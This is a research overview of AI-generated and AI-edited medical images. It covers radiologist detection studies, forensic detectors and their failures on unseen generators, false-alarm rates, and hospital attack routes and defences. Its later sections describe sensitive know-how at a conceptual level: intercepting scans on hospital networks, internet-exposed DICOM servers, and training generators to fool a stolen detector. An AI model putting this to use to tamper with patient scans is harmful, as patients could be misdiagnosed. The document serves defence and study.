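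Becker and colleagues found that their three readers were better at telling edited mammograms from originals when the images were larger. At 256 by 256 pixels, the readers' AUCs were 0.66, 0.50 and 0.48, so two of them did no better than chance. At 512 by 408 pixels, the AUCs were between 0.92 and 0.97. The researchers attribute the improvement to grid-like flaws that were easier to see in the larger images. But before the second test they had also told the readers the results of the first and roughly what flaws to expect, which may explain some of the improvement.

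The two studies don't really conflict, because resolution matters less than how well the GAN handles large images. Radiologists have few flaws to find when it handles them well, but can see its flaws more easily when it doesn't.

In the second test by Becker and colleagues, the readers recognised nearly all the edited images as edited, but the edits still made their cancer ratings less accurate. Knowing that an image has been edited doesn't reveal what the original showed, but in a hospital it would be a good reason to repeat the mammogram.

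### X-rays that show no real patient

The study that drew the most press attention, *The Rise of Deepfake Medical Imaging* (Tordjman et al., 2026), used X-rays generated entirely by an AI model rather than edited scans of real patients. Its results therefore apply only indirectly to diagnosis-relevant edits.

Seventeen radiologists from 12 centres in six countries judged 264 X-rays, half of them real. The first set had 77 images of various body parts made by OpenAI's GPT-4o and 77 real ones. The second had 55 chest X-rays made by RoentGen, a diffusion model from Stanford, and 55 real ones.

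The radiologists first assessed the quality of the images in the GPT-4o set and diagnosed them without knowing the purpose of the study. When asked afterwards whether they had noticed anything unusual, 7 of the 17 radiologists (41%) mentioned AI-generated images. *The Other Side of the Stethoscope*, an article for clinicians on deepfakes, misreports this as the radiologists identifying 41% of the synthetic images. It also wrongly states that the images were made with GAN-type methods rather than GPT-4o.

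Most of the radiologists had little reason to be suspicious. *AI-generated X-rays stump radiologists* (Blum, 2026) reports that 76% of them didn't know that tools such as ChatGPT could produce realistic X-rays. The radiologists' diagnoses were about 92% accurate on both real and synthetic images, according to the urgent-care journal JUCM.

Once they knew that some images were synthetic, the radiologists distinguished real from synthetic images in the GPT-4o set with an average accuracy of 75% (range 58% to 92%). Their average accuracy on the RoentGen set was 70%, and the difference between the two sets could be chance. Because half the images in each set were real, these averages correspond to a Youden's index of 0.50 and 0.40. The five Pittsburgh readers averaged 0.29 before the teaching session, but they judged a different kind of image, so the type of fake may not explain the whole gap.

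As in Pittsburgh, years of experience made no difference. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from RSNA, the radiological society that published the study, adds that specialists in bones and joints did better than other radiologists. This may be because many of the clues were in the bones. Tordjman describes the fakes as too perfect, with overly smooth bones, unnaturally straight spines, very symmetrical lungs and unusually clean fractures.

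Most of these clues would be absent from an edited scan, which keeps the patient's own spine, ribs and lungs. Only the overly clean fracture is a flaw in the sign of disease itself. A radiologist who has learned to look for perfect anatomy might even trust an edited scan more, because the anatomy around the lesion is real.

Tordjman and colleagues gave the same sorting task to four vision-language models. On the GPT-4o set, GPT-4o, which had made the fakes, was 85% accurate, and GPT-5, also from OpenAI, was 83% accurate. Llama 4 Maverick (59%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (56%) were barely useful, since guessing would give 50%.

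This advantage didn't fully carry over to images from another source. On the RoentGen set, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 75.5%, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026), while the best of the four models reached 89%. A model's score on one generator's images is therefore a poor predictor of its score on another's. The study ran from April to August 2025 and tested general-purpose models rather than purpose-built detectors.

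In another study of wholly synthetic images, Cronshaw and Williams used an adapted version of the diffusion model Stable Diffusion. The radiologists again identified about three in four of the fakes, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images*.

### Adding disease to a real X-ray

A more recent study, *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), compared wholly synthetic X-rays with ones based on a real image. The researchers gave two commercial image models, OpenAI's gpt-image-2 and Google's gemini-3-pro-image-preview, the written findings from 320 real X-rays that showed an enlarged heart, a collapsed lung, fluid around the lungs or pneumonia. For each set of findings, each model made one X-ray from the text alone and another from the text and a normal X-ray of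 someone of the same sex and similar age.

Four radiologists, with 4 to 20 years of experience, then judged whether each image was real or AI-generated. They caught 56.1% of the fakes made from text alone, but only 34.0% of those based on a real X-ray. They also called 7.6% of the real images fake, so Youden's index (the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate) was 0.49 for the text-only fakes and 0.26 for the others. Both kinds of fake used the same descriptions of disease, so the real starting image probably accounts for most of the difference. This suggests that the 75% accuracy on wholly synthetic X-rays overstates how well radiologists would detect edits to a patient's scan.

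Both models made more convincing images when they started from a real X-ray, but gpt-image-2 did better. Radiologists caught 30.2% of its images, compared with 37.8% of the Google model's. Collapsed lungs were the easiest fakes to recognise, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the models had trouble drawing the fine line at the edge of the lung. The radiologists often disagreed about which images were fake, especially among those based on a real X-ray.

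These fakes are closer to injections than the ones GPT-4o generated without a starting X-ray, but they are not strict diagnosis-relevant edits. Wang and colleagues measured the structural similarity between each fake and its starting X-ray, with a score of 1 for an identical copy. The averages were 0.68 for gpt-image-2 and 0.61 for the Google model, which suggests that both changed much more than the disease. An editor that left the rest of the X-ray unchanged might produce fakes that are even harder to recognise.

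The test conditions also differed from hospital work. Four-fifths of the images were synthetic, and although the readers didn't know the proportion, seeing so many fakes could have made them more suspicious. The readers also received the patient's age and sex and the finding each image was supposed to show, so they weren't making a diagnosis. Wang and colleagues didn't independently check whether the fakes showed the intended disease correctly.

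*RoentMod* (2026) describes a tool that adds disease to existing chest X-rays from a written prompt. A trainee radiologist and a qualified one each examined 400 altered X-rays without seeing the prompts, and they judged about 93% of the images realistic. Judging whether an image looks realistic is a weaker test than telling it apart from real ones. The requested disease was visible in 99% of the X-rays meant to show a lung mass and 92% of those meant to show an enlarged heart, but in only 70% of those meant to show a lung nodule, which suggests that text-guided editors can add large, obvious findings more reliably than small ones.

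Two studies suggest that the difficulty extends from X-rays to MRI scans. In *Evaluating normative representation learning in generative AI for robust anomaly detection* (2025), 16 radiologists rated the realism of original and AI-generated brain scans, and gave the originals only marginally higher scores. *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction* (2026) describes a GAN that turns one type of MRI image into another for patients with pituitary tumours. Two neuroradiologists called at least 80% of the images real, whether they were or not, and their Youden's indices were −0.03 and 0.04. The GAN hadn't added or removed any disease, so the study tested only whether its processing left visible traces.

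Comparing images side by side helped considerably. After the main test, Wang and colleagues returned to the fakes each radiologist had missed, using only those based on a real X-ray. They showed the radiologist each fake beside a real X-ray of the same disease and asked which was AI-generated. The radiologists chose correctly in 79.1% of the pairs with a gpt-image-2 fake and 84.4% of those with a Google fake, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. On the gpt-image-2 pairs, individual results ranged from 61.3% to 98.4%.

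A radiologist in a hospital would not know that one of two images was fake, and Wang and colleagues note that a matched real image is usually unavailable. The patient's earlier scan, if there is one, would be the obvious substitute, but none of these studies tested it. Comparing the two scans might expose changes to the ribs or image texture. However, an injected tumour absent from the earlier scan would look like a new cancer.

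## Can software detect an edited scan?

Software can measure properties of a scan that a radiologist can't see, such as how closely the brightness of one pixel follows that of its neighbours. In published tests, the best detectors classify between 92% and 100% of images correctly when the fakes come from a generator they trained on. They do worse on fakes from a generator they didn't train on, and some otherwise near-perfect detectors then do no better than guessing. Results on unfamiliar generators matter more for security because the attacker chooses the generator.

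### What detectors look for

A detector is a classifier that sorts images into genuine and altered instead of healthy and diseased. Most detectors learn exactly which clues to use from labelled examples of genuine and altered images, but their developers design them to favour certain clues.

One clue is noise. Every scanner leaves a fine grain in its images, and a generator may not reproduce it. The grain is faint next to the anatomy, so a network has to suppress the anatomy to measure it. In *CTForensics*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) do this by comparing each pixel with its neighbours:

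$$y(p) = \sum_i w_i\,\big(x(p_i) - x(p)\big)$$

Here *x(p)* is the brightness of a pixel, *x(p<sub>i</sub>)* is that of a neighbour, and the network learns the weights *w<sub>i</sub>*. A pixel of 100 with neighbours of 99 and 102 gives differences of −1 and 2, as does a pixel of 200 with neighbours of 199 and 202. Taking differences removes the overall brightness of the tissue and keeps the grain and edges.

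Generators also leave traces, such as the grid-like flaws in Becker's mammograms. A detector can look for fainter ones by converting the image into its spectrum, which shows how much of the image is made up of coarse and fine patterns. Li, Tan and colleagues found that the spectrum of genuine CT slices falls off smoothly from coarse to fine, while the spectrum of generated slices shows streaks and uneven amounts of fine detail. These distortions differ between generators, so a detector trained on one generator's images may not recognise another's.

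An edit may also leave signs at the edge of the altered region. Chen and colleagues asked doctors to write guidelines for inspecting suspicious scans. The doctors advised looking for lesions with unnaturally sharp borders, like those of a sticker, and for smudged or repeated texture where someone may have removed a lesion.

The guidelines also cover anatomy. A large brain tumour should press on the surrounding tissue and may push the brain's midline to one side. An aggressive lesion usually has swelling around it. Blood vessels in the retina should taper without breaks. A lesion with none of its usual effects is suspicious, and presumably so is a displaced midline with no tumour to explain it. These clues don't depend on the generator, so they should remain useful for longer than grain or spectra. But early disease may not have these effects yet, and a small lung nodule may never displace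 anything.

A different approach uses a diffusion model to detect generated images. *Time Step Generating* (2024), a paper on ordinary images, describes an earlier method called DIRE, which has a diffusion model reconstruct an image and measures how far the result differs from the original. DIRE assumes that diffusion models have more trouble reconstructing genuine images than generated ones. It is slow, and its results depend on how good the reconstructing model is. *Time Step Generating* skips the reconstruction and classifies the image using the network's estimate of the noise at a chosen step.

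*Back-in-Time Diffusion* (2025), co-written by Mirsky of the CT-GAN study, applies a related idea to CT and MRI. According to Pontorno, Guarnera and colleagues in *HexMIL* (2026), the method runs a single denoising step on the suspect scan and uses the remaining error to locate synthetic tissue. It doesn't need labelled fakes, so in principle it isn't tied to a known generator. Pontorno and colleagues write that it struggles with removals, but they give no figures for this and didn't test the method themselves.

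### Why tools for photographs fail on CT

A digital camera usually records one colour at each pixel and calculates the other two from neighbouring pixels. Most cameras then compress the picture. Both steps leave regular patterns, and many traditional forensic tools find edits by detecting where those patterns are disturbed.

A computer calculates each CT slice from X-ray measurements made at many angles, so the slice has no camera pattern for an edit to disturb. *M3Dsynth* (Zingarini, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2023) adds that hospitals don't usually compress CT images. Its tests therefore left out the traditional camera methods and used only neural networks.

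Networks trained on generated photographs and other everyday images also failed on edited CT scans. Zingarini and colleagues trained one detector design on everyday images from three generators in turn. Each version was at least 99.9% accurate on fakes from its own generator, but scored between 44.5% and 52.0% on edited CT scans, where guessing gives 50%, although the researchers had told it where in the scan to look. After retraining on edited CT scans, the same design scored above 90% on them but fell to about 50% on everyday images.

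Some detectors still make many errors after being retrained on medical images. In *Toward Medical Deepfake Detection*, Li, Xing and colleagues (2025) took five detectors designed for photographs or faces and retrained them on MedForensics, their collection of medical fakes. Average accuracy ranged from 60.5% to 71.8%, compared with 91.6% for their own detector. One of the five, AEROBLADE, scored 62.7%. Much like DIRE, it measures how well a separate network can rebuild an image. Researchers may tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, so the true difference could be smaller.

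### Known and unseen generators

The table below gives the results for the strongest detector in each test. The figures are accuracies unless marked AUC.

| Test | What the fakes are | Known generators | Unseen generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| M3Dsynth, location of the edit given | Local edits in lung CT | 97.3% to 99.5% | 91.6% to 97.7% |
| HexMIL, on M3Dsynth and CT-GAN scans | Local edits in lung CT | Not in the main results | AUC 0.84 to 0.99 |
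| MedForge-90K | Lesions added to or removed from real X-rays, brain MRI and retinal photographs | 99.2% | 92.9% on a mix of six known and four unseen editors |
| CTForensics | Mostly whole synthetic CT slices, plus local edits from two generators | 100% | 80.8% to 100% (local edits 89.8% and 91.1%) |
| MedForensics | Whole synthetic images of six types | 91.6% | 86.6% |

In all four tests that report accuracy on both seen and unseen generators, accuracy is lower on the unseen ones. The drop looks modest, but it could be larger in practice, because these are the best detectors and several of the tests are easier than a real attack would be.

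M3Dsynth contains 8,577 edits of real lung scans, 6,238 injections and 2,339 removals. Zingarini and colleagues made them with three generators: CT-GAN (a three-dimensional version of Pix2Pix), a three-dimensional CycleGAN and a diffusion model. Most of the edits enlarge a small nodule or shrink a large one, which attracts less attention than creating or erasing one. When the researchers trained detection software on edits from one generator and tested it on edits from the other two, average accuracy fell from 98.4% to 95.1%.

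A hospital would not know which part of a scan to check, so Zingarini and colleagues also tested detectors that search the whole scan. They set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of genuine scans. TruFor, the most consistent detector, caught 99.4% to 100% of edits from the generator it had trained on and 89.1% to 99.9% of edits from the others. Xception, a general-purpose network, was much less reliable. After training on diffusion edits, it caught 96.9% of them but only 37.8% of CycleGAN edits.

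M3Dsynth's unseen generators are only partly new to a detector, because all three generators use CT-GAN's procedure for cutting out a cube of tissue and blending it back. A detector could learn the traces of that procedure and use them to recognise edits from a generator it had never encountered.

The HexMIL results support this suspicion. Pontorno and colleagues trained their detector on one source of edits at a time and tested it on the others, using M3Dsynth's three generators and the scans from the original CT-GAN study. The detector divides each slice into patches and learns how much weight to give each patch and slice. Its AUC averaged 0.92 over the 12 pairs of training and test sources. The average was 0.96 when both sources came from M3Dsynth, 0.91 when the detector was trained on M3Dsynth and tested on the original CT-GAN scans, and 0.85 in the opposite direction.

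How a collection of edited scans was prepared seems to matter at least as much for detection as the type of generator. M3Dsynth's Pix2Pix edits and the original CT-GAN edits come from the same network design, but detectors trained on one set and tested on the other reached an AUC of only 0.88 in one direction and 0.85 in the other. A detector trained on the Pix2Pix edits and tested on edits from the diffusion model reached 0.99. The original CT-GAN collection has only about 100 edited scans, which probably also hurt the detectors trained on it.

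Pontorno and colleagues report that HexMIL's AUC is 9 percentage points higher than the next-best detector's, but that lead depends on how well they trained the other detectors. When they trained on Pix2Pix edits and tested on CycleGAN edits, TruFor had an AUC of 0.84 and HexMIL had 0.92. Zingarini and colleagues had reported that TruFor detected 95.9% of edits in the same combination at a 1% false-alarm rate, which implies an AUC of at least 0.95, higher than HexMIL's. They trained TruFor with outlines of the edited regions, which HexMIL doesn't need, so HexMIL may still be more practical.

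An edit is also harder to locate when the detector hasn't been trained on the generator that made it. HexMIL's most suspicious point lay inside the edited region in 92.6% of cases for known generators and 70.6% for unseen ones.

### Edits made with text-guided editors

MedForge-90K is the closest test to an attack with a ready-made image editor. It combines Chen and colleagues' 60,000 edits, half injections and half removals, with 30,000 real images, though their inventory of the released files lists 95,276 images. Their detector, an adapted version of the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B, outputs the coordinates of the suspicious region, then its reasoning, then a verdict.

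With all ten editors in the training data, it made 229 errors on 30,000 test images. Chen and colleagues then trained it again without four of the editors, including Nano-Banana and GPT-Image, and tested it on the same images. They report an accuracy of 93.94%, but this is the average of three overlapping figures: 92.86% over all images, 94.86% over real images and injections, and 94.09% over real images and removals. Because the test set has equal numbers of each kind, these figures reveal the error rates for real images (*r*), injections (*i*) and removals (*m*):

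$$\frac{r+i+m}{3} = 7.14\% \qquad \frac{r+i}{2} = 5.14\% \qquad \frac{r+m}{2} = 5.91\%$$

The solution is *r* = 0.7%, *i* = 9.6% and *m* = 11.1%. These rates also reproduce the paper's F1 scores for injections and removals. So the detector still rarely flagged real images, but it missed about 10% of edits, compared with 0.7% when it had trained on every editor.

Even this understates the problem, because the detector was already familiar with six of the ten editors. If it still missed only 0.7% of their edits, and each editor made the same number of edits, it must have missed about a quarter of those from the four new editors.

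The detector also misses more edits when their type is absent from its training data. When Chen and colleagues left out all injections, it missed 12.6% of injections and 1.1% of removals, by the same calculation. Other detectors were less accurate to begin with and also lost accuracy. Leaving out the four editors reduced the accuracy of SIDA-13B, the strongest of these other detectors, from 91.6% to 85.6%.

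Chen and colleagues also tested their detector on four other collections of medical fakes and report accuracies between 90.7% and 99.6%. The highest figure is for Med-Banana, an earlier collection by two of the same researchers, which may have been made with one of the same editing tools as MedForge-90K. Two of the others contained only fakes, so the researchers added real chest X-rays from MIMIC, a database that had also supplied real images for training. The detector could have scored well on those two partly by recognising which images came from MIMIC.

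### Whole synthetic images

Most of the fakes in the two remaining collections show no real patient, so they are poor substitutes for edits that could affect a diagnosis. They still show that an ordinary network can fail badly at detecting images from a new generator.

For CTForensics, Li, Tan and colleagues trained every detector on scans from a single generator, HA-GAN, which makes whole synthetic scans, then tested the detectors on HA-GAN and nine other generators. ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, scored 99.98% on HA-GAN and averaged 58% on the other nine. The researchers' own detector, which combines the pixel comparison described above with an analysis of the spectrum, averaged 95.6% on those nine.

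Only two of the ten test sets contain local edits. In one, CT-GAN added or removed tumours, and in the other, Stable Diffusion did the same. ResNet-50 scored exactly 50% on these sets. The researchers' detector scored 89.8% and 91.1%, while a rival, FreqNet, scored 98.5% and 97.9%. But FreqNet was close to chance on two of the whole-image generators, so a high average over many kinds of fake does not show which detector is best for edited lesions.

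The MedForensics dataset has 116,000 images across six types of imaging. Half are real, and the rest came from 12 generators. Li, Xing and colleagues also tested their detector on 1,000 real retinal photographs and 1,000 synthetic ones from a generator it hadn't seen. Accuracy fell from 91.6% to 86.6%. The new generator can't be the only cause, because retinal photographs were also a new type of image for the detector. Accuracy rose to 88.7% after they gave the detector a few examples from the new generator, without retraining it.

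### Is the detector recognising the edit?

A detector can separate two groups of images by any difference between them, including one unrelated to tampering. In CTForensics, all the genuine slices come from the CT-RATE collection, while the local edits come from the test set of *Back-in-Time Diffusion*. An edited slice is mostly real tissue, so a detector could tell the groups apart by scanner settings or image processing rather than by the tumour.

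The ResNet-50 results suggest that such differences exist. Li, Tan and colleagues report average precision, which measures how well a detector ranks fakes above genuine images. Guessing gives about 50% when the two groups are equal in size, and a completely reversed ranking gives 31%. ResNet-50 scored 33.7% on the CT-GAN edits and 33.5% on the Stable Diffusion edits, so it rated nearly all the edited slices as more genuine than the genuine ones. A small patch of altered tissue is unlikely to cause this, and the source of the slices is a likelier explanation. Unedited slices from the same scans as the edits would have made a better comparison.

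MedForge-90K has a different weakness. Many text-guided editors redraw the whole picture, and the dataset's real images didn't go through an editor, so the detector might recognise a redrawn picture wherever the lesion is. When it correctly identified a fake, the box it drew often matched the edited region only loosely. The overlap between its box and the true one averaged 32% of the area the two covered together. Chen and colleagues explain that their training rewards covering the edited region, not drawing a tight box around it. But a version that gave a verdict without a location was slightly more accurate (99.4%), so locating the lesion evidently isn't necessary for a high score.

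Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by having each editor redraw real scans without changing the disease and counting how many the detector flags. A detector that flags redrawn scans would still be useful against attackers, but it might also flag legitimate processing, such as the neural-network noise reduction some scanners already use. None of these studies describes a test on images processed this way.

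Not every edit in MedForge-90K would necessarily mislead a doctor. Doctors wrote the inspection guidelines, but a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, judged whether each edit had succeeded. Some of the injected lesions may therefore be unconvincing, and crude edits are probably easier to detect. Gemini 3 Pro was only 69.2% accurate when Chen and colleagues used it as a detector, which is less surprising given that it had helped select the edits for realism.

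Attackers can also adapt. Li, Tan and colleagues blurred, cropped and compressed their test images and added noise to them, and their detector lost about one percentage point on average, but its training had included blurred and compressed images. Such random damage is also much milder than a deliberate attempt to evade the detector. A GAN is already trained to fool one detector, its discriminator, and an attacker who obtained a hospital's detector could train the GAN to fool that one too. Zingarini and colleagues leave attacks on detectors to later research, and Chen and colleagues warn that forgers could use their published detector to improve their edits.

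### What happens when attacks are rare

Test sets usually contain at least as many fakes as genuine images, whereas almost every scan in a hospital is genuine. The real rate of tampering is unknown, but suppose attackers have edited 10 scans in a million. A detector with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity would catch 9.5 of them on average, but it would also flag 5% of the genuine scans, or about 50,000.

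The general formula for the share of alarms that are correct is:

$$P(\text{edited} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{s\,\pi}{s\,\pi + (1-c)(1-\pi)}$$

Here *s* is the sensitivity, *c* is the specificity and π is the share of scans that attackers have edited. In the example, the result is 0.019%, which means about one in 5,300 alarms is correct.

Better detectors reduce false alarms but don't solve the problem. The 1% false-alarm rate that Zingarini and colleagues used would produce about 10,000 false alarms per million real images. Chen and colleagues' detector, tested on familiar editing tools, flagged 89 of 10,000 real images, or 8,900 per million. Of those 89, 55 were normal retinal photographs, which had a false-alarm rate of 2.4%. A screening programme for eye disease sees mostly healthy retinas, so it would have more false alarms than the overall rate suggests.

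For half the alarms to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one genuine scan in 100,000. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher, researchers would need to test about 300,000 genuine scans without a false alarm. The MedForge test had 10,000 genuine scans, and the M3Dsynth test covered 150 patients.

Large scans also make detection harder. HexMIL divides a CT scan into blocks of 32 slices and gives the whole scan the score of its highest-scoring block. This can catch an edit that affects only one block, but each extra block adds another chance of a false alarm. If each block had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a scan with 320 slices, or 10 blocks, would have a 9.6% chance.

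ManTraNet, another detector in the M3Dsynth tests, was only 53% to 57% accurate at the standard threshold of 0.5. With a threshold set on genuine scans to give 1% false alarms, it caught 87% to 100% of the edits. A hospital would therefore have to set the threshold on its own scans, and probably check it again whenever it changed a scanner or its software.

Detectors are much more useful when there is already reason to suspect editing. Suppose an insurer examines 1,000 disputed scans, of which 100 are edited. A detector with 95% sensitivity and specificity would catch 95 of them and raise 45 false alarms, so 68% of its alarms would be correct. That is enough to justify a closer look at the flagged scans, but not to accuse anyone of fraud.

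### Would a detector for noise attacks catch an edit?

The detectors that Joel and colleagues built for noise attacks were almost perfect on CT and mammograms. They trained the detectors on noise from one method and tested them on noise from that method and two others, but not on edited lesions.

These detectors are likely to miss many edits. Joel and colleagues note that the features a network computes for medical images with added noise are almost completely separate from those of clean images, which makes the attack easy to recognise. A convincing injected tumour, however, should produce the features of a scan with a real tumour, and a convincing removal should produce those of a healthy scan.

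A noise detector might still catch some edits by accident. It could react to the change in grain across an image that an editor has completely redrawn, or to any adversarial noise that the Pittsburgh generators learned from the target model. CT-GAN changes only a small area and was trained independently of the target model, so there is much less for a noise detector to find.

Joel and colleagues' best detector used a ResNet-50, the same design that scored 50% on local edits in CTForensics after training on whole synthetic scans. The design alone doesn't show whether their detector would recognise such edits, because what a detector recognises depends heavily on its training examples, and theirs was trained only on noise. M3Dsynth is public and draws on the same collection of lung scans that Joel and colleagues used, so running their CT detector on its edits would be a simple test.

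## How could an edited scan reach a diagnosis, and what would stop it?

An edited scan does no harm until someone bases a decision on it. An intruder in a hospital would have to change the file after the scanner records the image and before the radiologist or the diagnostic model reads it. A person making a false insurance claim may only need to hand over an altered copy of their own scan. Digital signatures could expose most of these changes, but hospitals appear to use them rarely.

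### The route through the hospital

The scanner's computer saves each scan as a file in DICOM, the standard format for medical images. The file contains the image and details such as the patient's name and the date. The computer sends it across the hospital network to the picture archiving and communication system (PACS), which stores scans and delivers them to radiologists' viewing programs. A diagnostic model can also get the scan from the PACS.

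An alteration at any of these stages could go unnoticed unless the hospital has added a check. If an attacker edits the scan before it reaches the PACS, or inside it, the radiologist and the model both get the edited version, and their findings are likely to match. If the attacker edits it only in the radiologist's viewing program, the model still analyses the original, and its findings may differ from the radiologist's, which could expose the attack.

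The intruder also has little time. Mirsky and colleagues point out that a radiologist may read a scan immediately after the scanner produces it, which is one reason they made CT-GAN fully automatic. An edit made after the diagnosis would contradict the written report, though it could still mislead a doctor who later uses the scan for comparison.

With a hospital's permission, Mirsky and colleagues tested whether an intruder could reach scans on its network. They scanned a medical dummy and showed that they could intercept and alter the scan. The scan crossed the network twice, and its contents were readable both times, even though one transfer used an encryption protocol. The researchers reported the weaknesses to the hospital and its software supplier.

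The test covered one hospital, and radiologists misread CT-GAN's edits in a separate experiment. The study therefore demonstrates each part of an attack but not the whole sequence from intrusion to wrong diagnosis.

An attacker may also be someone who already has access. Mirsky and colleagues cite a 2018 Verizon report that attributed 56% of cyber-attacks on health care to insiders. Access controls in imaging were weak for a long time. *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging* (Eichelberg, Kleber and Kämmerer, 2020) reports that until 2004, the DICOM standard gave a workstation no way to tell the PACS which user was requesting an image.

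### Who would alter a scan, and why?

Mirsky and colleagues list nine possible goals for an attacker, from insurance fraud to murder. Erasing a cancer from a scan could delay treatment until it is too late, and adding a fake one could lead to unnecessary surgery. Some goals don't require any treatment. For example, a politician who believes they have cancer might withdraw from an election, and months of follow-up scans would prolong the uncertainty.

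An attacker could also extort a hospital by altering a few scans and demanding payment to reveal which ones, leaving the hospital unable to trust any of its archive. The edits wouldn't have to be convincing, and if the hospital couldn't check its scans, the attacker might not need to alter any.

But criminals who want money can already get it more simply by locking a hospital's files and charging for the key. The security company Forescout counted 461 public claims of such ransomware attacks on health-care providers between January and August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Medical devices patients rely on most are least prepared for quantum attacks* (2026). These claims suggest that criminals often get into health-care networks, and that most intruders have no financial reason to learn to edit tumours.

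Insurance fraud doesn't require an intrusion if the claimant alters their own scan. Patients sometimes carry scans between doctors on a disc, so the claimant may already have the file. Mirsky and colleagues note that this kind of fraud puts nobody else at risk of injury and could pay very well. Tordjman warns in an RSNA press release that a fabricated fracture could also support a fraudulent lawsuit.

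An intruder has to break into a network, and the patient's doctors may then order further tests that expose the edit. An insurance claimant controls the file and can choose what to submit, but has to persuade an insurer that has a reason to be suspicious and can ask the hospital for the original scan.

Research fraud can involve outsiders or insiders. A rival might break in to sabotage a drug trial, or researchers might alter scans in their own study. In the second case, the attackers are the people responsible for the data, so securing the hospital network offers little protection.

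### Exposed servers and the lack of confirmed cases

Thousands of imaging systems accept connections from the public internet. In January 2026, Yaben, Elzer and colleagues found 6,646 internet addresses that appeared to offer a DICOM service (*Is That Really My X-Ray?*, 2026). They removed 2,625 that looked like decoys or gave abnormal responses. Of the remaining 4,021 addresses, 3,979 accepted a connection without asking for credentials, and none of those used encryption.

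For ethical reasons, Yaben and colleagues did not try to retrieve or upload images, so they don't know how many of the systems would have allowed it. Not all of the systems were hospital archives. Only 256 matched a known PACS product, and many ran general-purpose software. The researchers later warned the owners, but in the next scan, fewer than 5% of the status transitions they recorded meaningfully reduced risk.

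Other counts are of the same order of magnitude. *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare*, by Huq and Alves, reports 3,627 exposed servers in more than 100 countries, based on data collected in November and December 2025. Huq and Alves work for TrendAI, which sells security products, but their total is close to the academic one. Forescout found more than 5,500 exposed medical information systems, about 2,200 (40%) of them PACS. Rapid7's *Your MRI is Online* (2026) reports more than 30 systems in the UK. Mirsky and colleagues found 1,849 DICOM servers and 842 PACS servers with a quick search for their 2019 paper, but the methods differ too much to show how fast the number has grown.

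An intrusion can also remain undiscovered for months. In November and December 2025, an unauthorised person accessed the PACS used by six South Korean military hospitals, which held images of 1.15 million people, according to Asia Today's *군, 115만명 의료정보 담긴 시스템 뚫렸다…국방부 “재발방지 대책마련* (2026). A security audit identified the problem only in April 2026, long after doctors would have acted on most scans from that period. Investigators estimated from network traffic that up to 8 gigabytes might have leaked, but they had not confirmed a leak. The article does not mention any altered images.

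Mirsky and colleagues, Huq and Alves, and RSNA all present altered scans as a risk, but none of them describes a confirmed case in patient care, insurance, litigation or research. This is only weak evidence that nobody has done it, because a hospital that doesn't check scans for tampering would probably explain an altered one as a misreading or a patient mix-up. Widespread injection of fake disease would be hard to hide, however, because surgeons and pathologists would repeatedly find no disease where scans had shown it. The lack of reported cases is therefore stronger evidence against widespread injection than against rare, targeted attacks or against removals, which leave surgeons nothing to investigate.

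Decoy servers could in principle show what intruders do with images. Yaben and colleagues ran one for 324 days, and most visitors who checked whether it was working never took data. They suspect that skilled attackers recognised the decoy and left, so the result shows little about how those attackers would treat a real archive.

### Encrypted transfer

Encryption scrambles a scan so that only a computer with the right key can read it. The usual method, Transport Layer Security (TLS), also lets the receiving computer detect changes made on the way. If both computers check each other's certificates, each can confirm the other's identity. Together, these checks would stop the kind of interception Mirsky and colleagues demonstrated.

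TLS protects a file only while it is being sent. If someone alters a scan on the scanner's computer, TLS delivers the altered scan intact. Hospitals can encrypt stored files too, but as Eichelberg and colleagues explain, a program has to decrypt data to use it. An intruder who has taken over a viewing program, or an employee with a valid password, works with the decrypted scan.

Encryption for DICOM has existed since 1999, but only five of the 3,627 servers that Huq and Alves found (0.14%) used the network port reserved for it. Others may have used encryption on a different port. Servers that anyone can reach are also likely to be among the worst protected, so this figure is weak evidence about hospitals in general.

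The evidence about traffic inside hospitals is scarcer and older. A PACS supplier with more than 2,000 installations told Mirsky and colleagues that its hospitals did not turn on encryption because it was "not common practice". Some older scanners and databases couldn't support it. MedCrypt's *Why Secure DICOM is Poorly Accepted* also describes adoption as surprisingly limited, though the company sells security for medical devices and so has a commercial interest in the problem. Help Net Security notes that hospital devices stay in service for years, and that updating their cryptography can require a new release from the manufacturer, recertification or new hardware.

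### Signatures made at the scanner

A digital signature stays with the file after it arrives. The scanner first computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes unpredictably if even one pixel changes. It then signs the hash with a private key that only the scanner holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature:

$$s = \operatorname{Sign}_{k}\big(h(x)\big) \qquad\qquad \text{accept } x' \text{ if } \operatorname{Verify}_{K}(s) = h(x')$$

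Here *x* is the scan the scanner signs, *x′* is the scan the viewing program receives, *h* is the hash, *s* is the signature, *k* is the private key and *K* is the public key. If an intruder paints in a tumour, *h(x′)* no longer matches the signed hash. The intruder can compute a new hash but can't sign it without the private key. Unlike a detector, this check works equally well on a perfect edit, because it doesn't depend on how the image looks.

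A creator signature in the DICOM standard shows that the pixels haven't changed since the device made the image, according to NEMA's *DICOM PS3.15 2024c* (2024). An authorization signature shows that the pixels are the same ones a technician or physician saw when approving the image, according to NEMA's *DICOM PS3.15 2026c* (2026). If an intruder altered the scan before approval, an authorization signature would certify the edited version.

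Neither signature proves that an image accurately shows the patient. An edited scan will pass the check if someone edits it before the scanner signs it, or signs it with a stolen private key. A genuine scan of another person will also pass unless the signature covers the patient's identity.

The table shows which alterations each method would expose if a hospital used it correctly.

| Where the alteration happens | Encrypted transfer | Scanner signature, checked when the file is opened |
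|---|---|---|
| On the scanner's computer, before signing | No | No |
| Between the scanner and the PACS | Yes | Yes |
| In the PACS | No | Yes |
| In the viewing program, after the check | No | No |
| In a copy that a claimant submits | No | Yes, if the insurer insists on a valid signature |

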